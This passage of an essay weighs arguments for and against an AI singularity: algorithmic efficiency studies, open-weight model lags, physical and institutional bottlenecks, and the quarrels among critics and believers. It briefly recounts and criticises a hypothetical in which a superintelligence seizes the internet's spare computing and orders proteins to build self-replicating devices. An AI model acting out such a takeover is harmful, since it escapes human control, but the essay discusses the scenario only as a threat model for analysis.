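Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. This counts against the idea that AI has advanced mainly through small improvements. The figures are rough because the researchers extrapolated from models with at most about 29 million parameters (adjustable internal settings), which is tiny by 2023 standards. A factor of 6.5 also remains unexplained and may come partly from better data or from many small improvements that the researchers didn't test. The study stops in 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length.

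A few large ideas don't necessarily produce sudden leaps. In the experiments, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The estimate for the computing budgets of 2017 is about 77 times. Although the idea arrived all at once, its benefits grew over several years as companies bought more computers, which may be why performance seems to improve more smoothly than new ideas appear. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes an earlier review by Grace, which found that improvements in fields such as chess and physics simulation formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years".

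The largest of these ideas also spread beyond the company where it was developed. Researchers at Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model the following year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out what this dependence on scale could mean for a sudden takeoff. Let C be capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used for training. The usual assumption is that C = A × T, so algorithms that are ten times better make AI ten times more capable at once. The paper's extreme alternative is

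C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Suppose automated researchers raise A to 1,000 overnight. Capability stays at 10,000, because T is still 100, and it rises only as the company gets more computing power. A laboratory whose software leapt ahead would then have to wait for chips.

The real relationship is probably less strict. The paper itself offers another explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers found ideas suited to large computers because their employers kept buying larger ones. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for and find different ideas.

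### How far behind is everyone else?

If one laboratory were pulling far ahead of the rest, its rivals' models should be falling further behind. One test is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14.

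How far open models lag behind the leading ones depends on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may tune their models to the public tests, or the questions may end up in the training data, so the shorter figures probably understate the lag.

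These lags are short by historical standards. The Wrights' lead over Curtiss was several times as long. Large ideas have also kept spreading quickly. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length in September 2024, and about four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and its weights. The leading American companies are often even closer to each other, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind were at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

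A short lag in time can mean a large gap in ability. If some ability doubles every 3.6 months, a company four months behind has a little under half as much of it as the leader. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would leave the company with a sixteenth as much, and if it fell to a week, the leader would be more than 100,000 times ahead. Simultaneous invention would offer little protection at that speed, because a rival that made every discovery independently a few months later would still be far behind.

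All these comparisons also leave out models that companies haven't released. METR's assessment of Anthropic showed that the best public model is a poor guide to what a leading company has. If a company uses its best model in research for months before selling it, its real lead exceeds its public lead by about that much time. The real lead could also grow without outsiders noticing, because the public lag depends partly on when the company releases its models.

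Hanson's expectation that ideas will leak is less reliable in these conditions. Google published the Transformer for anyone to use, whereas Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. Secrets still may not last long, because employees change jobs and spies steal. But if the gains from new algorithms depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a rival that learns the secret also needs enough computers to use it.

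## Can intelligence replace experiments, construction and adoption?

In *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that believers in a singularity forget that most inventions need more than computers before anyone can use them. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence can solve problems without experiments or physical work. He called that belief a fallacy in a 2017 essay.

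The original essay attacks a story in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and learns to design new proteins in a few hours more. It then emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later a courier delivers them, and they assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced ones. The reasoning behind such stories goes roughly like this:

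1. A superintelligent system could work out how to make some new thing, such as a cure for cancer.
2. Nothing else stands in the way of making it and using it.
3. Therefore it will soon exist and be in use.

Hardly anyone would defend the second premise, which may be why it usually goes unstated. The protein story includes two days for delivery but no time for failed attempts, so the first batch has to work even though nobody has ever made anything like it.

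People have to gather evidence that a design works, build it, and change how they work to use it. Each of these steps causes its own delay.

### Waiting for evidence

Several theories can fit the same observations, and a cleverer physicist may think of more of them. Kelly argues that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In biology, experiments also take time. Researchers have to wait for cells to grow, and a study of whether a drug prolongs life can't end before any difference in survival has had time to appear.

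Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine on January 13, 2020, days after the virus's genome was published. American regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18. A superintelligence that produced the same design in a second would have saved a few days out of eleven months. Most of that time went to testing and manufacturing, but some went to procedure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

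Simulations can replace some experiments. Kelly replied in 2017 that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that researchers still have to test it against reality. That is right, but the omitted details may not affect the result. Astronomers, for example, predict eclipses centuries ahead with models that ignore almost everything about the planets except their masses and movements.

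Thinking can replace some experiments but not others. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Finding one shape by experiment could take a laboratory months or years, and AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. The AI in Kelly's story solves a similar problem in an afternoon. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had found by experiment over half a century, and there is no comparable record of how human bodies respond to drugs that no one has taken yet.

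### Building things

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva took about ten years to build. Power stations and advanced factories usually take one to three years, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took ten months.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that paper, think construction could still become very fast if robots built the factories that make more robots. In their example, automated factories could double in number every two years if all of them worked on making more factories. If only three-quarters do, the number doubles about every two and a half years. Much higher speeds seem physically possible, since fruit flies in ideal conditions can double their total weight in less than a week.

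A doubling time of two and a half years would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown, but the growth would start from a small base. If automated factories began as a thousandth of industry, they would need ten doublings, or 25 years, to match the size of today's industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect outside investors to speed up the early years, which is plausible given how profitable such robots might be. But people would still have to build the first generation, which takes years however intelligent the designer is.

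### Forty years for the electric motor

A working machine may still have little effect for decades. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economic historian Paul David replied in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) that electricity had been just as slow to raise productivity. His *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) dates the first central power stations to 1881 and the surge in factory productivity to the 1920s.

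Figures from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, show how motors spread through American factories in between.

| Year | Total factory power (million horsepower) | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Motors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 1909 | 18.1 | 4.6 | 25% |
| 1919 | 28.4 | 15.6 | 55% |
| 1929 | 41.1 | 33.8 | 82% |

Devine (1983) gives a slightly lower share, about 78%, for 1929, 45 years after motors first appeared in a factory.

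In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power down to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors often kept the shafts and used each motor to turn a section of them. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains that the big gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts to support, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, with the machines placed in the order the work reached them. Workers could also rearrange one department without shutting down the rest.

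An owner usually needed a new factory to get these benefits, and few would abandon one that still worked. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, and many firms built new plants during the investment boom of the 1920s. American manufacturers' output relative to the labour and capital they used had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

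Electricity was only part of the cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to choose and use their workers carefully. In the 1990 paper, David could link only about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors. The forty years also include a long period when electric power was expensive, so they overstate how long reorganization alone takes.

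AI can spread faster than electric motors did because it runs on computers that people already own. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots within three years of ChatGPT's release. But just as factories had to replace their old drive shafts, organizations would have to change how they divide up work, check it and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A superintelligent adviser might design a better arrangement in an afternoon, but staff, customers and regulators would still have to accept it.

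People sometimes have good reason to adopt AI slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that where mistakes can be dangerous, people adopt AI decades after it becomes possible. One of their examples is a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

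### When half the process takes no time

Suppose a company takes ten months to design a product and ten more to test it, build it and get people to use it. If AI made the design instantaneous, the other steps would still take ten months, so the whole process would be only twice as fast. Even a much more intelligent machine could not speed up design any further. This is Amdahl's limit again, with physical and social delays in place of serial computing.

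Some steps can run in parallel, and the longest required one then sets the minimum time for all of them. If testing takes ten months while other staff spend four months preparing the factory, preparing it faster does not shorten the ten months.

The example assumes that AI cannot shorten the other ten months, which defenders of rapid progress mostly dispute. Their argument also doesn't require those months to disappear. Kelly concluded in 2008 that people need not worry about a singularity in their lifetimes, but a delay of ten months, or even ten years, is much shorter than a lifetime.

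### Finding ways round the limits

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agrees with much of what Kelly says. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days. He lists five constraints: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. But he thinks AI can find ways around many of these over time. For example, it might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals.

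He applies this to clinical trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Weaker drugs do need larger trials. By the usual standards, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that raises survival from 50% to 55%, but fewer than 20 in each group if the drug raises survival to 90%. A cleverer designer could therefore shorten testing by producing a better drug.

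Safety testing is harder to speed up in this way. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one person in 1,000. They also have to wait for effects that take years to appear.

Amodei argues that a lack of intelligence holds biology back more than a lack of data. His main evidence is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive over half of the field's progress. He adds that the same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill, and that many could have come earlier. His example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that scientists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. He says that people knew about the natural system in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use.

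CRISPR gene editing is a weak example of an invention that greater intelligence alone could have produced much sooner, because it also depended on data and experiments. In 1987 researchers had only noticed some odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA and didn't know what they were for. An experiment first showed in 2007 that the sequences protect bacteria from viruses, and the editing tool followed in 2012. A superintelligence in 1987 might have guessed the function sooner, but it would have had few virus genomes to compare the sequences with, and someone would still have had to test the guess.

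Amodei expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence and each takes time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar forecast for technology as a whole. They think that once AI matches human researchers, a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Using the growth model that economists apply to innovation, they calculate that this would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Even in their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows ten-million-fold.

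Those figures treat research as pure thinking. To allow for laboratories, equipment and physical work, MacAskill and Moorhouse use

research effort = thinking^0.7 × physical inputs^0.3

With no new equipment, ten million times as much thinking then counts as about 80,000 times as much research effort, still far more than 600. But the formula lets thinking replace equipment without limit. It implies that a field could lose 99.9% of its laboratories and keep up its pace by doing about 19 times as much thinking, which few experimental scientists would believe.

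In a footnote, they make a stricter calculation, assuming that extra researchers gradually run out of work that doesn't depend on waiting for experiments. Ten million times as much research effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas don't get harder to find. They admit that on these assumptions the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

They also point out that the century is an average across fields. Medicine could make no progress while mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy parts of biology advanced quickly. Averaging makes the forecast easier to fulfil but less important to anyone waiting for a new medicine.

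If they are right, however, life would not stay normal despite the delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test, and people would have walked on the Moon in 1929. Governments and voters would have thought no faster than they do now. Human affairs could become unpredictable at that speed, even though every experiment and factory took time.

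### Where thinking is enough

Kelly's charge fails in mathematics, where thinking and checking are enough, without experiments or construction. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that Lean can check. The result implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule, no fast method can guarantee even slightly better answers than the standard ones, unless a huge class of seemingly intractable problems is easy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

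These proofs had little immediate effect outside mathematics. Number theorists had long ago worked out much of what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and the other proof mainly rules out methods that programmers didn't have. Some mathematical discoveries could have immediate effects outside mathematics, such as a fast way to break the codes that protect bank transfers. But most of what people want from a singularity, including cures, energy and material wealth, depends on the physical world.

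Construction causes hardly any delay in software, because a finished program is already the product and copying it costs almost nothing. If intelligence can take a product almost straight from design to use in any part of the economy, it should be able to do so in software.

### Code, releases and productivity

Economic evidence from 2026 suggests that intelligence doesn't yet replace experiments, construction and adoption. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match.

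The slowest-step argument predicts a gap of this kind. Suppose coding had been about 36% of the work behind a release, and the other 64% included deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing the code. If coding became 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) and everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by 30%. Even instantaneous coding would raise them by only 56%. The calculation is rough, since 180% is the top of a range and a release in 2026 may contain more than one did before.

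A second study shows a company changing faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise, which is reassuring about quality. But developers under such an order can double the number partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and a pull request isn't yet something a customer can use.

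The national figures are mixed. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The government had revised the figure upwards partly because of business investment, fuelled by the construction of AI infrastructure. Spending on data centres counts as output whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive. Output per hour, a better measure of AI's usefulness, was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

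There is no sign of an economic singularity in the productivity figures, but David's history is a reason not to read too much into this. In American factories in 1910, motors were spreading quickly while productivity hardly moved. Believers in AI can't treat flat productivity as evidence for their forecast, though, because productivity also stays flat when a technology disappoints.

### Bottlenecks as a starting point

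Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. They criticize both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who want to keep existing institutions as they are.

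Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and others answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but they think the second group should also ask whether regulators and researchers can make testing faster, for instance by doing more of it on computers.

Critics cite Amodei's prediction of a compressed century as an example of the view that superintelligence will remove the obstacles by itself. This seems unfair, because his essay discusses clinical trials at length and considers ways to improve them. The two sides disagree about how quickly people and institutions can change with AI's help, and neither has measured this.

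Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models, which should help show whether the gap will last.

### What would count against each side

The first evidence against those who emphasize delays would probably come from software. If releases and downloads caught up with coding within a year or two, organizations would be adapting faster than they did to the electric motor. The evidence would be stronger if new drugs routinely went from first idea to approval in two years instead of ten or more, or if productivity grew 5% a year for several years across most of the economy. A single fast vaccine or a burst of spending on data centres would not be enough.

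The forecasts by Amodei and by MacAskill and Moorhouse are harder to test because they start only when AI reaches a certain level. Amodei at least describes that level in some detail, as systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. Both sides would have to agree on when such systems arrived, or the forecasters could explain any slow decade by saying that AI wasn't yet good enough. Amodei's forecast for biology would fail if laboratories used such systems for ten years and still produced important treatments at today's rate.

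## Do critics of the singularity commit fallacies of their own?

Some critics spend less time on the evidence for a singularity than on why people believe in one. They say the belief substitutes for religion, helps AI companies raise money, or spreads among people who mostly talk to each other.

Arguments of this kind led to a public quarrel in September 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander, who considers superintelligence a serious danger, accused Steven Pinker of promoting, among other claims, the idea that people fear AI only because they are male. Pinker (2026) denied this in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He calls most stories of AI doom preposterous but distinguishes attacking an idea from attacking a person. By that standard, explaining why people believe in a singularity is not a criticism of the idea.

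### Religion, money and a closed community

The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil best. Fisher and Severini report that he calls the singularity our "destiny" and expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it saturates the universe. When asked in a documentary whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." In a conversation with Gilman in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026), Kevin Kelly discusses the singularity alongside the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven.

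Other believers are less like prophets. Vinge declared the singularity inevitable in 1983 but later gave a talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He suggested that slower progress might give programmers time to rewrite decades of bad software, but might also worsen humanity's chances of surviving the century. Someone who held the belief purely on faith would have little reason to plan for being wrong. The resemblance to religion also proves little on its own, since a warning that an asteroid will hit the Earth sounds like a prophecy too, yet astronomers can check it with a telescope.

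The commercial explanation comes in several versions. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the loudest prophets are the people building the systems. In O'Sullivan's view, talk of catastrophe makes them look like indispensable guardians who need huge investment and little regulation, and it distracts from present harms, such as software that dictates the movements of warehouse workers. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, also calls AI doom a story the industry has imposed. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fisher and Severini, thinks some executives spread fear to get regulation that would protect them from new competitors.

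One account says companies spread fear to avoid regulation, and another says they spread it to bring regulation about. Either could be true of a particular company, but a motive that can explain opposite aims is weak evidence for both. It also can't explain everyone's views. Good wrote in 1965, when there was no AI industry to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about self-improving superintelligence.

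The social explanation has some good evidence. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that many people in AI safety and the overlapping rationalist and effective altruist movements have come to hold the same views about superintelligence. In his book on superintelligence, Bostrom used expert surveys to argue that human-level AI would probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators. In the more recent survey, only 31% of the people invited replied, and those who thought the question silly were probably less likely to reply.

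The biased sample is a serious flaw in the surveys, which can't show what AI researchers in general believed. When Grace and colleagues asked a wider group about the intelligence explosion in 2016, more doubted the argument than accepted it. But a biased sample can still give a reasonable answer, and a forecast of human-level AI by 2050 looks less hasty in 2026 than it did at the time.

Disbelief in the singularity also has social causes. Fisher and Severini criticize universities for dismissing questions about the distant future of technology, especially when they come from the technology industry. The need for investors gives executives a motive to believe in the singularity, and scholars who worry about looking foolish have a motive to doubt it.

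### What a motive can show

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves in experiments, and the daydream is not evidence either way.

The source of a claim does matter when people can't check the claim themselves. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's AI has greatly sped up its research. If the company would announce this in 90% of cases where it was true and 80% of cases where it was false, an announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to about 33%. If an independent evaluator would confirm it in 90% of the true cases but only 20% of the false ones, a confirmation should raise the estimate to about 66%.

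A motive to exaggerate makes testimony less informative, but it doesn't make it evidence for the opposite. Such motives are a good reason to prefer METR's assessment of Anthropic to Anthropic's own statements, and to remember that Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish. They don't affect Good's argument, because anyone can check its steps without trusting him.

### Two kinds of sceptic

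Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists", and divide both them and sceptics into weak and strong. Weak sceptics accept that long-range forecasts of technology are worth making, but disagree with transformationalists about how fast progress will be or what shape its curve will have. Modis is the main example. Strong sceptics think such forecasts are meaningless or not worth the effort. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, deliberately limited his estimates of AI's effects to the next ten years.

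Strong scepticism about forecasting is hard to maintain consistently. Someone who thinks that nobody can predict the technology of 2050 has no grounds for predicting that there will be no singularity by then. People who refuse to forecast also tend to make an implicit forecast by planning as if little will change.

Fisher and Severini conclude that believers carry a heavy burden of proof, partly because they must assume that exponential progress will continue. Kurzweil does assume this, but Good's argument doesn't depend on a historical trend. They also say the debate depends on questions that may never have full answers. Some of those questions have since become measurable, at least roughly. In January 2025, when Fisher and Severini wrote, nobody had published an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at a leading company.

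### Missed dates

Believers in a singularity have often predicted dates that turned out to be wrong. Henry Adams first expected thought to reach its limit in 1921, and Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) is subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", a reference to the old joke that fusion power is always 20 years away.

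The joke is a fair comment on forecasters, but inferring from their failures that a singularity will never come would be a fallacy. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that in 2000 someone gave a singularity a 50% chance of happening by 2100, with every year equally likely, and a 50% chance of not happening by then. After 26 years without one, the chance that it will happen by 2100 falls only to about 43%, and the chance for each remaining year rises slightly, from 0.5% to 0.57%. Repeated failure is stronger evidence against a particular method, so anyone who still used Adams's square roots would deserve little attention.

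Some of the dates haven't passed yet. Vinge's range ends in 2030. In November 2026, Pinker noted in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that a scenario called "AI 2027", which Alexander helped to write, gave 2027 as its authors' single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year and still give it only a 15% chance. If the year passes without the predicted event, the forecast loses some credibility, but the forecaster had given that outcome an 85% chance.

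### Limits that moved

In 2017 Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin wrote in Communications of the ACM that a jump from current AI to superintelligence was "more than fanciful". They pointed out that almost all recent advances had needed large amounts of labelled data and come in narrow tasks such as image recognition. They also said that the strongest chess player was a human team using computers.

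These descriptions were reasonable at the time. Since then, language models have learned from unlabelled text, and a single model can translate, write programs and prove theorems. The best chess programs no longer need human partners. Dubhashi and Lappin were also right that AI did not improve itself in the way Good had imagined, and people still direct its improvement. But the limits of AI in 2017 were poor evidence for their conclusion that the chance of a singularity in the foreseeable future was "exceedingly small", because so many of those limits proved temporary.

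A similar disagreement took place in 2022. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker and several others were more impressed by the blunders of the language model GPT-3, while Scott Aaronson and Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls one blunder in which GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander expected larger models to manage this and Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 had no difficulty.

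In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville claimed, more carefully, that top human forecasters were still ahead of every language model on questions about politics or society. He was probably right at the time. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a forecasting tournament, and he withdrew his suggestion that language models might be unsuited to the task. He works with a company that makes such agents, but the tournament's rankings are public.

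A present limit is better evidence about the future if there is reason to think more computing power or better training won't remove it. The time a drug takes to show its effects is such a limit, unlike a model's past trouble with trophies.

Aaronson, who once wrote a post called *The Singularity Is Far*, has changed his mind more completely than most. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that in September 2026 Aaronson wrote that the singularity "has already started; it’s just wildly unevenly distributed". His test is whether he would have agreed twenty years ago that the latest news looked like the beginning of a singularity. He says he would have, and that people shouldn't change their criteria now.

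The test is useful against sceptics who demand a new achievement each time AI reaches the last one. But people's expectations twenty years ago could have been wrong. Many of them assumed that a machine able to prove important theorems would be able to do almost everything else, but Aaronson still has no machine to unload his dishwasher. A sceptic can fairly change the criteria for a reason other than AI having met them.

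### Trends that must stop

Quiggin's article republishes his 2005 post *Singularity draft review*, a review of Kurzweil's book. A commenter on that post asked why anyone who agreed that Moore's law would end should expect it to last another 30 years, or even another five minutes. But the fact that a trend must end doesn't mean it will end soon. Chips had hundreds of millions of transistors in 2005, and by 2022 some had more than 100 billion.

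Another commenter, Tyler Emerson, defended Kurzweil with an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd. Lloyd calculated that the laws of physics would let a one-kilogram computer perform up to about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second, compared with 10¹⁶ for a supercomputer that Japan was planning at the time. Such a high limit gives little support to the claim that physics will stop progress soon. It doesn't show that computers will approach the limit, though, because heat, cost or lack of demand could stop progress much earlier.

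In 2023 Pinker said of language models, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander replies that progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has a compelling argument for putting the limit at any particular point, such as just below human ability. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes, as Modis did with internet use, that growth must be near its limit. But not knowing where progress will level off is no evidence that it will level off far above human ability, and believers in a singularity need a separate argument for that.

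### Demanding a blueprint

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, of the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, made an argument in a video that would end the discussion if it worked. The mathematician Olle Häggström, a colleague at the institute, transcribed it. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The claim that AI will probably surpass people by 2030 depends on machines building machines smarter than themselves.
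2. Nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would need to carry out to do this, because people don't know how to build such machines either.
3. The claim is therefore purely speculative, and there is no rational basis for concern.

Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that this argument proves too much, because nothing in it is specific to AI. People don't know exactly how to build any technology that doesn't exist yet, so the argument would be a reason to dismiss all of them. It would even rule out economists' growth forecasts, which rely mainly on new technology.

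Häggström's main example is nuclear energy. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, though nobody yet knew how to build one. Hattiangadi's reasoning implies that Roosevelt should have ignored them.

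The reply succeeds, and AI provides a further reason to reject the demand. Developers train models without specifying the operations the models will perform. Nobody in 2020 could have listed the steps by which a language model would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody could list them all now. Companies couldn't have built today's systems if they had needed such a list first.

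But the nuclear example shows only that a technology without a blueprint can arrive soon. People also imagined antigravity machines without a blueprint, and nobody has built one. Szilard and Einstein had evidence that Rutherford lacked in 1933, because scientists had since discovered fission. Hattiangadi is right that a date such as 2030 needs support, but measurements of how quickly AI is improving and how much research it does can provide it. Häggström recommends the paper by Chan and colleagues for this reason. This evidence may be weak or strong, so a critic has to examine it before calling the forecast baseless.

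### The best case for doubt

Sceptics have better arguments than these. In the passage Alexander quotes, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

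Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without special training in each skill. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people and rats. These patterns are good evidence that many abilities improve together, but they don't show that all abilities improve equally fast, or that a better model doesn't need experiments. Pinker's point holds against anyone who expects omniscience, but Good's argument requires only that machines do AI research better than people, and a machine with many weaknesses might do that.

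Pinker also distrusts numerical odds of disaster. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) reports that Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". The criticism is fair, since there is no record of similar events from which to calculate the odds. The same criticism applies equally to a sceptic who calls the chance negligible.

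Quiggin's more exact argument concerns the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly people respond when computing gets cheaper. If the elasticity is 1.5, halving the price makes people buy about 2.8 times as much computing, so they spend 41% more. If it is 0.5, they buy 41% more and spend 29% less. After ten halvings, spending would be 32 times its original level in the first case and a thirty-second of it in the second. As with the elasticity that Nordhaus studied, growth accelerates only if the value is above 1. If it is below 1, computing stops mattering much to growth as it becomes almost free.

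The economy continues much as before only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. He thinks it has been close to 1 for decades. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (November 29, 2026), Quiggin says that AI could take over the economy if superintelligent agents become a reality, or it could transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged. He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible at present but adds that "no one can tell for sure".

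This argument is a good example of how to doubt the singularity without committing a fallacy, because it links each possible value of a measurable quantity to a consequence. Its main weakness is that the elasticity may change. In the past, people wanted computers to store files and send messages, and they may want far more computation if it can do a lawyer's or an engineer's job.

Williams defends what he calls responsible scepticism. He accepts that AI is improving quickly and doesn't assume that machines can never do what people do. He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He doubts a view that combines three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. If each prediction had a 50% chance of coming true, given the ones before it, the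 chance of all three coming true would be one in eight.

Williams admits that he knows of no decisive argument against the view, and a one-in-eight chance of the largest change in history would still be substantial. He also thinks the strongest sceptical arguments are only about the speed and scale of the change. They are reasons to expect slower self-improvement, more uneven superintelligence and more gradual social change than believers do, but not reasons to expect AI to develop in a different direction.

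### The forecasters' record

Recent forecasts give some idea of how well a sceptical starting point has worked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made predictions and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts on global risks, and the others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. According to Williams, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

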